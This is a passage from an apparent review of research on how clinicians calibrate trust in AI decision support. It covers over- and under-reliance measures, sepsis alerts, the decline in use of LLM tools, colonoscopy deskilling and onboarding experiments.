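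Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, gave radiologists fuller feedback and saw no gain. Eight radiologists looked for prostate cancer on MRI scans from 75 patients, first alone and then with an AI system's prediction. Their accuracy was 63% alone and 66% with the system, while the system's own accuracy was 69%. At least 30 days later, each radiologist received a summary comparing her accuracy alone, the system's accuracy and her accuracy with its help. She had to answer a question about these figures before starting 100 more cases.

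Fifty of those cases had also appeared in the first round. On these, the radiologists' assisted accuracy was 66% before the feedback and 65% after it, compared with 70% for the system. Their average trust in the system was 3 out of 5 after the first round and 2.5 after the second, and they complained that it marked areas without cancer. These ratings come from only eight people and may mean nothing, but they do not suggest that seeing a table of results made the radiologists trust the system more.

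Besides getting feedback, the radiologists in the second round saw the AI system's prediction at once, without first recording their own answer, and this made them follow it more often. The design therefore can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of seeing the advice first. The null result still contrasts with Lu and Yin's experiment, in which laypeople relied more on a model when they heard that it had been more accurate. Radiologists have their own views of prostate scans, and they may see no reason to drop them because a system was six points better on 75 cases. This would be partly justified, because 75 cases is a small sample.

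### Asking physicians to judge the advice first

Another idea is to make clinicians consider whether the advice is right. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested this with 20 physicians in Japan. Each physician read 20 case histories, each with an AI system's list of ten possible diagnoses, and had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses of their own. The list included the correct diagnosis in exactly half of the cases. Ten of the physicians also had to say, for each case, whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list.

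The extra question did not improve diagnostic accuracy. Physicians who answered it named the right diagnosis in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% in the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. They judged correctly whether the list contained the right diagnosis 61.5% of the time, not much better than chance. They said it did in 87 of 100 judgements when the diagnosis was on the list, and in 64 of 100 when it was not.

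Physicians were much more accurate on the cases where they had judged the list correctly (54.5% against 20.8%). Sakamoto and colleagues treat good calibration as a contributor to good diagnosis, but good diagnosis could easily be what improves calibration, because a physician who recognises appendicitis can both name it and check whether it is on the list. Nobody told the physicians afterwards whether they had been right, and they could not learn from the question where the system tends to fail. Training that shows a system's limits can provide that information.

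### First impressions, errors and slow recovery

People's trust in an automated system depends on the order in which they see its right and wrong answers. The order wouldn't matter to an ideal learner who assumes that the system stays the same, because ten right answers and 11 wrong ones give an expected accuracy of 48% in any sequence. Choudhury and colleagues cite experiments by Rittenberg and colleagues in which trust sometimes declined while a system's reliability was improving, and was hard to rebuild after people had used a poorly performing system. Choudhury and colleagues' own experiment can't test whether order affects clinicians' trust, because both series opened with the same sequence of right and wrong advice.

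It sometimes makes sense for clinicians to consider the order of the cases they have seen. If the maker may have updated the model last week, recent cases deserve more weight than old ones. A bad first impression is harmful when a clinician still relies on it after the system has improved.

Errors also seem to affect trust more than successes do. Choudhury and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues, who found that people adjust their trust after each interaction and react particularly strongly to failures. Part of this stronger reaction is rational, because after a run of right answers an error is less expected than another success. After four right answers, the ideal learner expects 83% accuracy. A fifth right answer raises her estimate by about 2 percentage points, and a wrong one lowers it by about 12, so the error changes her estimate five times as much. An experiment can show that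 people overreact to errors only if it finds a larger imbalance than this.

Errors damage trust more when the system makes them confidently. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), people bet on an AI system's answers, and a few confident but wrong answers were enough to reduce their trust, which then recovered very slowly. These people were not clinicians, but clinicians also use stated confidence. In the dermatology experiment, dermatologists switched to the network's answer more often when its confidence was high. Its confidence averaged 72% when it was right and 35% when it was wrong. If a system is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, clinicians can't use its confidence to tell them apart.

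These mechanisms explain how the general level of trust changes, which is only part of the problem. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, 53 of the 68 nurses and physicians accepted the correct advice at the seventeenth case, despite all the errors they had seen by then. The mechanisms predict instead that these clinicians would have become wary of everything the system offered. They still trusted the system but could not tell which recommendations to reject. Lower trust would have made them reject more of the right advice as well as more of the wrong advice.

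### Is over-reliance or under-reliance more common?

Researchers disagree about whether clinicians adjust their trust when they are shown the outcomes, and clinical experiments seem to support both sides. In Choudhury and colleagues' study, participants accepted half of the wrong advice and rejected only a sixth of the right advice. Choudhury and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice made physicians' diagnoses worse, and many of the physicians followed it repeatedly.

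By contrast, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, conclude that under-reliance is more frequent and more serious than over-reliance. They combined results from more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings: knee MRI, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and three kinds of endoscopy. Each clinician recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI system's answer, and then gave a final diagnosis. The system was simulated and was about 80% accurate in the settings where they report its accuracy.

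When the system's advice differed from their answer, clinicians kept their own answer 72% of the time. If their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they kept the wrong answer nearly twice as often as they corrected it. They rarely switched from a right answer to a wrong one because of wrong advice.

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found a stronger version of the same pattern in 223 dermatologists. The dermatologists switched answers in only 10% of cases where they were initially wrong and the AI system was right, and kept their answer in 86% of cases where they were right and the system was wrong. The advice raised their accuracy by about one percentage point. They would have gained about 15 points if they had followed the system in every disagreement.

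Much of the conflict arises because the two sides count different cases. The usual over-reliance rate includes cases where the clinician had already made the same mistake alone. Cabitza et al. and Küper et al. count only cases where the clinician first disagreed with the system. The published counts from Chen et al. and Maron et al. are detailed enough to calculate both measures.

| Experiment | AI accuracy | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Gave up a right first answer for wrong advice | Kept a wrong first answer despite right advice |
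|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhury and colleagues | 48% | 50% | 16% | – | – |
| Sakamoto and colleagues | 50% | 64% | 13% | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues, first round | 69% | 65% | 20% | 11% | 73% |
| Maron and colleagues | 82% | 65% | 18% | 39% | 54% |

The dashes mark experiments in which clinicians gave no answer before seeing the advice. The figures for Sakamoto and colleagues show how physicians judged the AI list, which is not quite the same as whether they accepted or rejected it.

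The over-reliance rate is at least three times the under-reliance rate in all four experiments when all advice is counted. But under-reliance is higher in both experiments that allow a comparison limited to cases where the clinician initially disagreed with the AI. Whether the same radiologists appear to trust the AI far too much or far too little therefore depends on the measure. In Chen and colleagues' first round, the radiologists ended up agreeing with 120 wrong predictions, but they had already reached the same wrong answer alone in 112 of these cases.

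The usual over-reliance rate counts as over-reliance some mistakes that clinicians would have made without the AI system. The measure based on disagreement leaves out the harm done when a system gives the same wrong answer as a clinician and makes her more confident in it. When the dermatologists and the network were both wrong, the dermatologists' average confidence rose from 62% to 70%. The disagreement measure also can't be used for systems that show their advice before clinicians make their own judgment, as most products in the clinic do.

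The AI system's accuracy does not explain the difference between the two sides. Accuracy in the table ranges from 48% to 82%, but the rates in the third and fourth columns change little. Accuracy does have a large effect on the number of mistakes of each kind, because a more accurate system gives clinicians more right advice to reject and less wrong advice to accept. Suppose that, whatever the system's accuracy, clinicians accepted 50% of wrong advice and rejected 16.5% of right advice, as in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment. With a system that was right 48% of the time, they would accept about 26 wrong recommendations in every 100 cases and reject 8 right ones. With a system that was right 90% of the time, they would accept 5 wrong ones and reject 15 right ones. The two mistakes would be equally common at an accuracy of about 75%, so under-reliance could well be the more frequent mistake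 with a good product, even among clinicians who accept half of its errors.

Clinicians' behavior seems to depend more on the task than on the system's accuracy. In the six settings that Cabitza and colleagues compared, radiologists reading knee scans kept a wrong first answer roughly six times as often as they corrected it. Specialists reading spinal X-rays corrected a wrong first answer roughly four times as often as they kept it. The system was 80% accurate in the first setting and 78% in the second. The spinal specialists also deferred to it more than any other group, although it was less accurate than they were on average. Only seven of them took part and they read 12 X-rays each, so the size of the difference between the two groups is uncertain. The groups also differed in experience and in the difficulty of their cases.

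Cabitza and colleagues give each setting a single score for appropriate reliance, and the pooled score is 28%. This low figure is easy to misread because, when the clinician and the system were both right from the start, the case counts as a success only if the clinician's confidence then rose. A doctor who was right and already certain lowers the score if their confidence stays the same after the system agrees.

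A count of mistakes also leaves out how much harm they do. A radiologist who keeps a wrong answer despite good advice leaves her patient no worse off than without the AI system, but giving up a right answer for bad advice does harm the patient. In Chen and colleagues' first round, radiologists corrected 29 mistakes with the system's help, missed 80 chances to correct one, and made 8 new mistakes by following it. They used the system poorly, but it was still a net benefit. The balance can be worse when a model's errors are systematic. Bjelogrlic and colleagues describe a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and explaining the predictions did not prevent this.

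## How does reliance change over months of routine use?

The main evidence about how clinicians' behaviour changes during routine use is the software's log, which records who opened an alert, when, and what they clicked. A log rarely contains the right answer, so it can show whether clinicians use a system more or less than before, but not whether they use it more wisely. In interviews, clinicians can explain what they have learned about a system, but usually nobody checks whether they act on it.

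### A sepsis alert at five hospitals

Johns Hopkins introduced TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), a machine learning alert for sepsis, at five hospitals in 2018 and 2019. The alert appears as an icon in the patient list and does not interrupt anyone. A clinician who clicks on it sees why it fired and records whether she thinks the patient has sepsis.

*Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) analysed two years of these responses. TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 31,591 of them. Clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of the flagged patients, and for 73% within three hours.

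Clinicians who had recently answered a TREWS alert were more likely to answer the next one. When a patient with sepsis had no antibiotic order before the alert, these clinicians were 22% more likely than others to respond within three hours (95% interval 19% to 26%), after adjustment for the patient's condition, the shift and the workload. They were also less likely to dismiss an alert about a patient who had sepsis.

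This association may not mean that exposure changed anyone's behavior. A doctor who likes alerts will answer the first one and the tenth, while a colleague who dislikes them will answer neither, so comparing the two would make experience look effective even if neither changed during the year. Emergency doctors also see most of the first alerts, work under a sepsis protocol and spend more time in the electronic record. Henry and colleagues adjusted for working in the emergency department but had no information about clinicians' attitudes to such tools. Researchers would have to compare each clinician's earlier and later responses to separate learning from this kind of selection.

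Experienced users may have dismissed fewer real cases because they had learned to recognise good alerts, or because they confirmed more alerts of every kind. The analysis of dismissals covered only patients with sepsis, so it can't show which explanation is right. Across all users, clinicians confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated on patients who met a definition of sepsis applied to the records afterwards, and about 25% of those they evaluated on other patients. This gives rough rates of 29% for under-reliance and 25% for over-reliance. The over-reliance figure is less certain, because the definition requires organ dysfunction, which early antibiotics may have prevented in some patients whose alerts were right.

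Clinicians more often dismissed alerts for patients with sepsis when the patient lacked its key symptoms or was severely ill in other ways, or when the alert came in the evening or at night. Doctors are most likely to miss sepsis on their own in the first two groups, so they were dismissing alerts where they probably needed them most.

When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner than when clinicians dismissed the alert or did not respond in time. Clinicians probably confirm alerts and order antibiotics faster in obvious cases, so the alert may not account for the whole difference. Henry, Saria (the senior researcher) and the university also stand to earn money from a company that licenses the technology.

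Clinicians' experience with an earlier sepsis alert may have affected how they received TREWS. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study of 20 TREWS users at a community hospital, reports that the hospital's previous alert was a pop-up that followed fixed rules. A quieter system would have compared well with the pop-up from the first day, before anyone had learned how accurate the new system was.

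### Radiologists who say they have learned the tool's errors

Some clinicians describe having learned to calibrate their trust in AI. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who had each used AI on chest X-rays for four years and read about 31 films a day. The radiologists said they had learned which findings the software tends to get wrong, and that they rechecked those and moved faster through the ones it handles well. Several said they form their own opinion of the film before consulting the software.

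The recurring errors they named were false alarms, where the software mistook nipple shadows, ECG leads or bone artefacts for disease. As with mammograms, radiologists can learn about false alarms from their own cases much more easily than about missed disease. The interviews are therefore better evidence that radiologists learn to recognise a tool's false alarms than that they learn what disease it misses.

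The radiologists' accounts are also only self-reports. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong did not watch them read films or check how often they caught the software's errors. They recruited only radiologists with at least three years' experience of such software, so they would have missed anyone who tried it and gave up. The radiologists may not have needed experience with the software to learn where it fails. One said clinical training alone lets radiologists guess where false positives are likely. To test whether long use helps radiologists catch the software's errors, researchers could compare new and long-standing users of the same software on films where its errors are known, after matching them for years in radiology.

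The radiologists also described colleagues whose trust did not seem calibrated. One said newly qualified doctors tend to accept the output without question, and another said some doctors are afraid to contradict it, so they accept it even when it is wrong. But most participants believed too little trust was more common than too much.

### Tools that clinicians stop opening

Logs from two newer systems show that use fell within weeks. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an October 2026 report in *Nature Medicine* on SHAKED, a decision support system built on several large language models. A hospital gave SHAKED to doctors in one of two emergency units, and the trial followed 1,138 patients across both. Doctors' use of it fell from 68% to 30% over four weeks. Use also fell within each shift, and the odds that a doctor would open it dropped by 28% with each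 extra hour on duty. If a doctor opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift and the odds kept falling at this rate, she would open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue. That fits the decline within a shift, although doctors may also have been busier later on, or had more patients whose treatment they had already settled. It does not explain the decline over four weeks, because doctors get some rest between shifts. Curiosity may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which patients the system was useful for. They did use it selectively, and the odds that they opened it were about three times as high when they needed a radiology consultation. Doctors noticing mistakes is a less likely explanation, since expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, though even appropriate advice can be useless to a doctor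 who already knows what to do.

The second system, made by Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, summarises patients' charts. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) describes a 90-day randomised trial of the tool by Chin and colleagues, reported in August 2026. The trial involved 284 outpatient clinicians in 42 specialties. Clinicians interacted with 21.5% of summaries in the first month and 10.5% in the third.

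Among these clinicians, those with the tool reported less burnout and a workload 27.4 points lower on a 400-point scale. But 57.1% of users raised concerns about its inaccuracy or limitations, and those who would advise colleagues against it outnumbered those who would recommend it by 22 percentage points. The tool saved them about one second per chart. Whether a hospital called the tool a success or a failure would have depended on whether it had measured only burnout or only use.

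Chin and colleagues assigned the tool at random, so their comparison of burnout between the two groups is fairly strong evidence. Randomisation does not help to explain the fall in use, since only one group had the tool. Clinicians may have opened fewer summaries because they distrusted them, or because they had learned to open them only for patients with long histories, which would be good calibration.

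A falling average can also hide differences between people. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a one-month hospital pilot in which 18 of 28 senior physicians used a language model every day and five stopped after first trying it. In Chin and colleagues' trial, clinicians dropping out explains only part of the decline. The share of clinicians who used the tool in a month fell by about a quarter, while interactions fell by half, so those who kept using it must have opened fewer summaries too.

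Use can also rise. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports a study of OpenEvidence, a website that answers clinicians' questions using the medical literature. Its monthly active users grew from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and the number of questions per user roughly doubled.

| Tool | Period | What the logs measured | Start | End |
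|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAKED (Yesil) | 4 weeks | Doctors' use of the system | 68% | 30% |
| Chart summaries (Yesil Science) | 90 days | Clinicians active in the month | 88.7% | 66.2% |
| Chart summaries (Yesil Science) | 90 days | Summaries that clinicians interacted with | 21.5% | 10.5% |
| OpenEvidence (TechTarget) | 30 months | Active users who returned the next month | about 70% | about 90% |

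OpenEvidence differs from the other two mainly in that clinicians choose to use it, and those who dislike it stop. A hospital installs a summary tool for everyone, including people who never wanted it. As loyal OpenEvidence users build up, the share who return can rise even if nobody's trust changes. The company also supplied the study's data and employs three of its authors.

### False alarms and alert fatigue

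Alerts also interrupt clinicians, which summaries and search tools don't. A clinician who gets so many alerts that she stops responding to them properly has alert fatigue. This is a form of disuse, caused in large part by false alarms.

Most alerts for an uncommon condition are false even if the model is fairly accurate. Suppose that 2% of patients have sepsis, and that an alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, which means that it stays silent for 90% of patients without sepsis. Among 10,000 patients:

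- 200 have sepsis, and the system flags 160 of them.
- 9,800 do not have sepsis, and the system flags 980 of them.
- 980 of the 1,140 alerts, or 86%, are therefore false.

About one clinician in five would get ten false alerts in a row at the start (0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.22). She might reasonably stop looking at the alerts before she saw a correct one, and would then have little chance to change her mind. Lee and See described this loop between distrust and disuse in industrial operators.

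Detecting more of the sepsis cases would barely lower the share of her alerts that are false. Even with a sensitivity of 100%, 83% would be false. Raising the specificity from 90% to 95% instead would lower the share to 75%, because it would halve the number of false alarms among the 9,800 patients without sepsis.

TREWS was close to this last case. It flagged 82% of patients with sepsis and about 5% of the rest, so roughly three in four flagged patients did not have sepsis by the later definition. Clinicians still evaluated 89% of its alerts, so a high share of false alarms does not by itself lead to disuse. Henry and colleagues suggest that clinicians responded partly because TREWS raised fewer false alarms than comparable systems, fitted into the existing record and showed the reasons for its alerts. Even so, clinicians were less likely to respond in time when their unit had received many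 alerts in the previous 24 hours. This held after adjusting for new admissions, so busy wards probably don't fully explain it.

The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial alert, fared much worse. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023. That figure is not directly comparable with the 89% for TREWS, which counts recorded evaluations rather than acknowledgements. It also covers a single year, so it does not show whether staff responded at first and then gave up, or never responded much.

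Many of the Epic model's correct alerts were probably of little use either. A measure of how well it identified high-risk patients fell from 87% to 53% when evaluators used only data from before a clinician had ordered a blood culture. Much of its measured performance came from data showing that clinicians already suspected an infection. A doctor who gets a correct sepsis alert after ordering the culture learns nothing from it and has one more reason to ignore the next.

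An alert that is usually wrong can still be worth checking. In the example above, if each check takes five minutes, a clinician spends about 35 minutes checking alerts for every patient with sepsis the system flags. Most hospitals would consider this worthwhile if she would otherwise have missed the sepsis, but not if she had already started treating it.

Dismissing alerts can also become a habit. A clinician who closes alerts without reading them will not notice when a new version becomes more accurate, but one who has considered them and found them poor might. Researchers could distinguish habit from judgment by improving an alert and checking whether clinicians start responding to it again. Managers can also try to get clinicians to respond to alerts more often through direct encouragement, as a network of Kenyan clinics did in a trial period described later.

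### Colonoscopy without the AI system

Clinicians who keep using a system also risk becoming worse at working without it. Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the live video. A common measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

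Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, using records from the three months before and after the centres introduced AI software for detecting polyps. They counted only colonoscopies done without the software. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 colonoscopies before its introduction and 22.4% of the 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

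*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, treats this as an early signal. The study used existing records and had no comparison group of centres without the software. Differences between the patients in the two periods, the season or an unrelated trend may have affected detection. Even if exposure to the AI system was the cause, the endoscopists may have kept their skills but got used to waiting for a mark on the screen, so that they searched less actively when none could appear. That would be a habit they could drop. Eye-tracking research by Troya and colleagues gives some support to this explanation, because it found that endoscopists' eyes travelled less over the screen when they used the software.

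In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) looked for a lasting loss of skill. They followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the AI software, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

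| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced group found more polyps with the software, but they did not clearly learn anything they could use without it. Their average detection rate looks higher after the software was removed than at the start, mainly because the mix of endoscopists changed. The three with the lowest detection rates at the start did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, so they counted for less. If every endoscopist had kept her original rate, the group's average would still have risen to about 36%. Pedersen and colleagues used a statistical model that accounts for this and found almost no change from the first phase to the last.

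They found no sign of lasting harm in either group. The intervals around their estimates rule out a fall in the odds as large as the 31% in Poland, but not one of about 20%. Skill that the less experienced endoscopists gained over the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases could also have hidden some loss.

The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using the software in other colonoscopies when their unassisted detection fell, whereas the Norwegian endoscopists no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may fade once exposure ends. The Polish detection rate also includes adenomas smaller than 5 mm, which the Norwegian rate excludes. Finally, the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the software than without it, and if they paid little attention to it, they had little opportunity to become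 dependent on it.

Two other studies provide inconclusive evidence against a general loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after the software arrived, but ordinary improvement with practice could have offset a loss over that time. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that endoscopists who had trained with the software later performed better than those who had trained without it. The study included only six endoscopists, so differences in individual talent could easily explain the result.

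### Judging the system with weaker skills

A clinician who loses skill also becomes a worse judge of the AI, because her own reading is often the only check on it at the time. Suppose the software marks 90 of 100 polyps, and an endoscopist would find 80% of polyps by herself, whether or not the software marks them. She notices 8 of the 10 it misses, so as far as she can tell, it has found 90 of 98, or 92%. If her own detection rate falls to 50%, she notices only 5 of the misses, and the same software seems to have found 90 of 95, or 95%.

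An endoscopist may come to trust polyp-detection software more because she is noticing fewer of its mistakes. If she then searches less herself, she will notice even fewer, and the software will seem more accurate still. The effect is larger if she and the software tend to miss the same polyps. False marks are less of a problem in colonoscopy because a pathologist can examine whatever she removes, but a radiologist who has become less sure of normal anatomy may have no similar check.

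Researchers have not shown this loop at work in a clinic. The studies by Budzyń et al. and Pedersen et al. measured how many growths endoscopists found, not how well they judged the software. But in the experiment by Choudhury et al., clinicians seemed to recognise wrong advice more through their medical knowledge than through feedback about the system, and the Thai radiologists gave a similar account of how they spot false alarms. If clinicians mostly judge advice this way, years of experience with a system can't fully replace the skill to do the task without it. A hospital can detect a loss of that skill only if clinicians still do some work unassisted, as the Polish endoscopists did, and someone records the results.

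## What can training before first use achieve?

Onboarding is the training and practice a clinician receives before she first uses an AI system on patients. It could save her years of learning from her own cases. A radiologist who sees 30 cancers a year can't tell which kinds the system misses, but the maker or the hospital may already know and could tell her on the first day. Experiments show that people can learn such facts in advance. It is less clear whether they then make better decisions, and most experiments on this question used laypeople.

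### What pathologists wanted to know

Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after they used a prototype AI system. The pathologists wanted to know about:

- its strengths, meaning the kinds of case it handles well
- its limits, meaning the kinds of case it gets wrong
- its design objective, because a model tuned to miss as few cancers as possible raises more false alarms, so each alarm means less
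- its point of view, such as how strict it is on borderline cases, where pathologists themselves differ

Clinicians may ask for information that turns out not to help them. Most experiments since then have tested information about an AI's limits, in very different forms.

### Teaching by example

A system's developers may have thousands of past cases to show a new user, who has time for perhaps ten. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, choose the practice cases by predicting what the learner will conclude from each one. Their method works in four steps:

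1. Model when the person defers to the AI. Before training, she is assumed to defer whenever she thinks her own chance of error is too high. After training, she compares each new case with the practice cases. If it closely resembles some of them, she does what they taught her, and the most similar ones count most. Otherwise she falls back on her old rule.
2. Find the right action for each past case, by checking whether the person or the AI is less likely to get it wrong.
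3. Choose the practice cases one at a time. The algorithm always adds the case that would remove the most errors from the simulated learner's decisions, and it also sets how far the lesson extends to similar cases.
4. Teach each case. The person answers it herself or defers, then sees the truth, the AI's answer and the recommended action. She also sees two contrasting cases, one inside the region where the lesson holds and one outside it. Finally, she writes the lesson down in her own words.

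Choosing cases one at a time may not produce the best possible set, but Mozannar and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse it can be. If L is the learner's expected loss, or roughly her number of errors, then

L(chosen set) ≤ (1 − 1/e) × L(best set of the same size) + (1/e) × L(no training)

The chosen cases achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the possible improvement. If the simulated learner makes 40 errors per 100 cases without training and 20 after training on the best set, it makes at most about 27 after training on the chosen set. The proof covers only the simulated learner, and only when every case in a region calls for the same action.

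The algorithm also needs information about the person's own errors. In one set of simulations with 30 practice cases, an untrained learner's accuracy was about 17 percentage points below that of someone who always made the better choice between her own judgment and the AI's. Training cut this gap to about 6 points, but only to about 13 when the algorithm had no information about the learner's errors. A hospital that has audited the AI system but not its radiologists would also lack this information.

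Mozannar and colleagues then tested the method on 150 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the rest. One group of 50 practised on nine cases chosen by the algorithm, and 25 of them worked out which topics the AI was bad at. Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as "AI is good at people", and 11 wrote something irrelevant. In a group that practised on cases chosen by an older method, only 14 of 50 worked out the AI's weak topics.

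The trained group scored 58.2 out of 100 on the test, and an untrained group scored 57.6. The untrained group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, and the trained group could not, so the comparison somewhat favors the untrained group. Within the trained group, those who had learned the pattern scored 62.8 and the others 53.5. Careful people may write better lessons and also answer more questions correctly, so this gap does not prove that the lessons helped.

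Even the people who had correctly written down which topics the AI was bad at often kept asking it about them. They scored 53 on the questions they handed to the AI, and handing over questions at random would have scored 47.

### Rules that an algorithm finds

Half of the learners had failed to describe the AI's weak spots, so Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated that step in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their algorithm finds groups of cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A large language model then describes each group and revises the description when the algorithm finds cases that don't fit it. For one group of road images, the first description mentioned highways at night, and two rounds of corrections added the lack of traffic.

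Every participant who worked with the AI first saw a one-page card about it, inspired by the study of pathologists. The card described the AI's inputs, outputs, training data and objective, and gave its accuracy overall and on particular kinds of case. Some then took lessons. In each lesson, they tried a practice case, found out whether they and the AI were right, and read the rule for similar cases. They repeated any lesson they got wrong.

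The participants were laypeople from Prolific. One task was to spot traffic lights in blurred road images, and the other was to answer multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

| Accuracy | Road images | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, after the card | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after the card and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

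The lessons raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points on road images and made no difference on exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons why they didn't help on the exam questions. GPT-3.5's answers came with explanations and often with expressions of doubt, so people could already tell when to be careful. The model was also about 20 percentage points more accurate than the people it was helping.

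The fracture detector described earlier, which is right on 96% of adult films and 64% of children's, shows why that gap matters. Suppose a doctor sees equal numbers of each, is right on 85% of both, and must either follow or ignore the detector on each film. If she knows only that it is 80% accurate overall, she should ignore it and will be right 85% of the time. If she knows both figures, she can follow it for adults and rely on herself for children, and be right 90.5% of the time. But a doctor who is right on only 60% of each should follow the detector for every patient, so knowing the separate figures would not change her decisions. Lessons about where a system fails therefore help most when clinicians are about as good as the system overall but make different mistakes.

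The gain on road images was only just statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Another group practised with feedback on cases from a different algorithm, without reading the rules, and reached 80.4%. That is too close to 82.6% to show that the rules added anything to the practice. The people who saw only the card were shown the AI's accuracy for several kinds of image but did no better than people working alone, so reading a list of error rates seems not to have been enough.

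Neither of these studies tested clinicians. Radiologists might gain less from such lessons because they can already guess where false alarms will occur, as one of the Thai radiologists said of his colleagues. Or they might gain more, because they would understand a rule about bone artefacts better than a crowd worker understands one about night-time highways.

### Accuracy on similar cases

A system can also show its record on similar cases beside each new piece of advice. Wang, Gurney and colleagues (2026) recommend this to designers of clinical systems in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, based on a study of 272 people. Showing the AI's accuracy on similar past cases improved their decisions, but stating its overall accuracy did not.

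None of this evidence comes from physicians. The original experiment is in Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*. Its participants were American adults from Prolific, who looked at census records of Californians and guessed whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. Some worked alone. The others saw the predictions of a model that was right 80% of the time, in one of four forms:

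- the prediction alone
- the prediction, after a statement that the model was 80% accurate
- the prediction with the model's confidence in it
- the prediction with the model's overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people

To produce the last figure, Behzad and colleagues trained a decision tree, a simple model made of yes-or-no questions, to predict where the main model would be wrong. The tree sorted people into groups, and participants saw how often the main model had been right about each person's group. This was a fairly weak guide, because the tree was right only 66% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. The tree had also learned from the main model's training data, on which the main model was right 90% of the time instead of 80%. A hospital that wants such figures should calculate them from patients the model has never seen.

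The two papers disagree about overall accuracy. Behzad and colleagues report that any information about the model's performance improved decisions compared with none. The papers may be comparing different groups, since one group had no AI and another had an AI without performance figures.

The overall figure plausibly had little effect here because participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they could estimate the model's accuracy during the ten practice cases and the 40 that followed. The figure is more useful to clinicians who rarely learn outcomes, as it was to the participants in Lu and Yin's second experiment.

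Wang and colleagues also report that the figure for similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment's design. The AI was wrong on eight of the 40 main cases, and Behzad and colleagues chose four of those eight so that its confidence would be misleading. They also ensured that the figure for similar cases was above 80% whenever the confidence was, so both numbers were misleading on the confident errors. The figure for similar cases may still have helped by being less extreme than the confidence score, but the finding is based on four cases per person.

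Participants who made better decisions did not report understanding the AI better. Wang and colleagues conclude that people calibrate their trust through exposure more than explanation. Participants saw the local accuracy figure beside every case, so the result is more direct evidence for showing local accuracy during use than for teaching it beforehand.

### The mix of practice cases

Practice also gives people a general impression of how good a system is, and badly chosen practice cases can make that impression wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but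 only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

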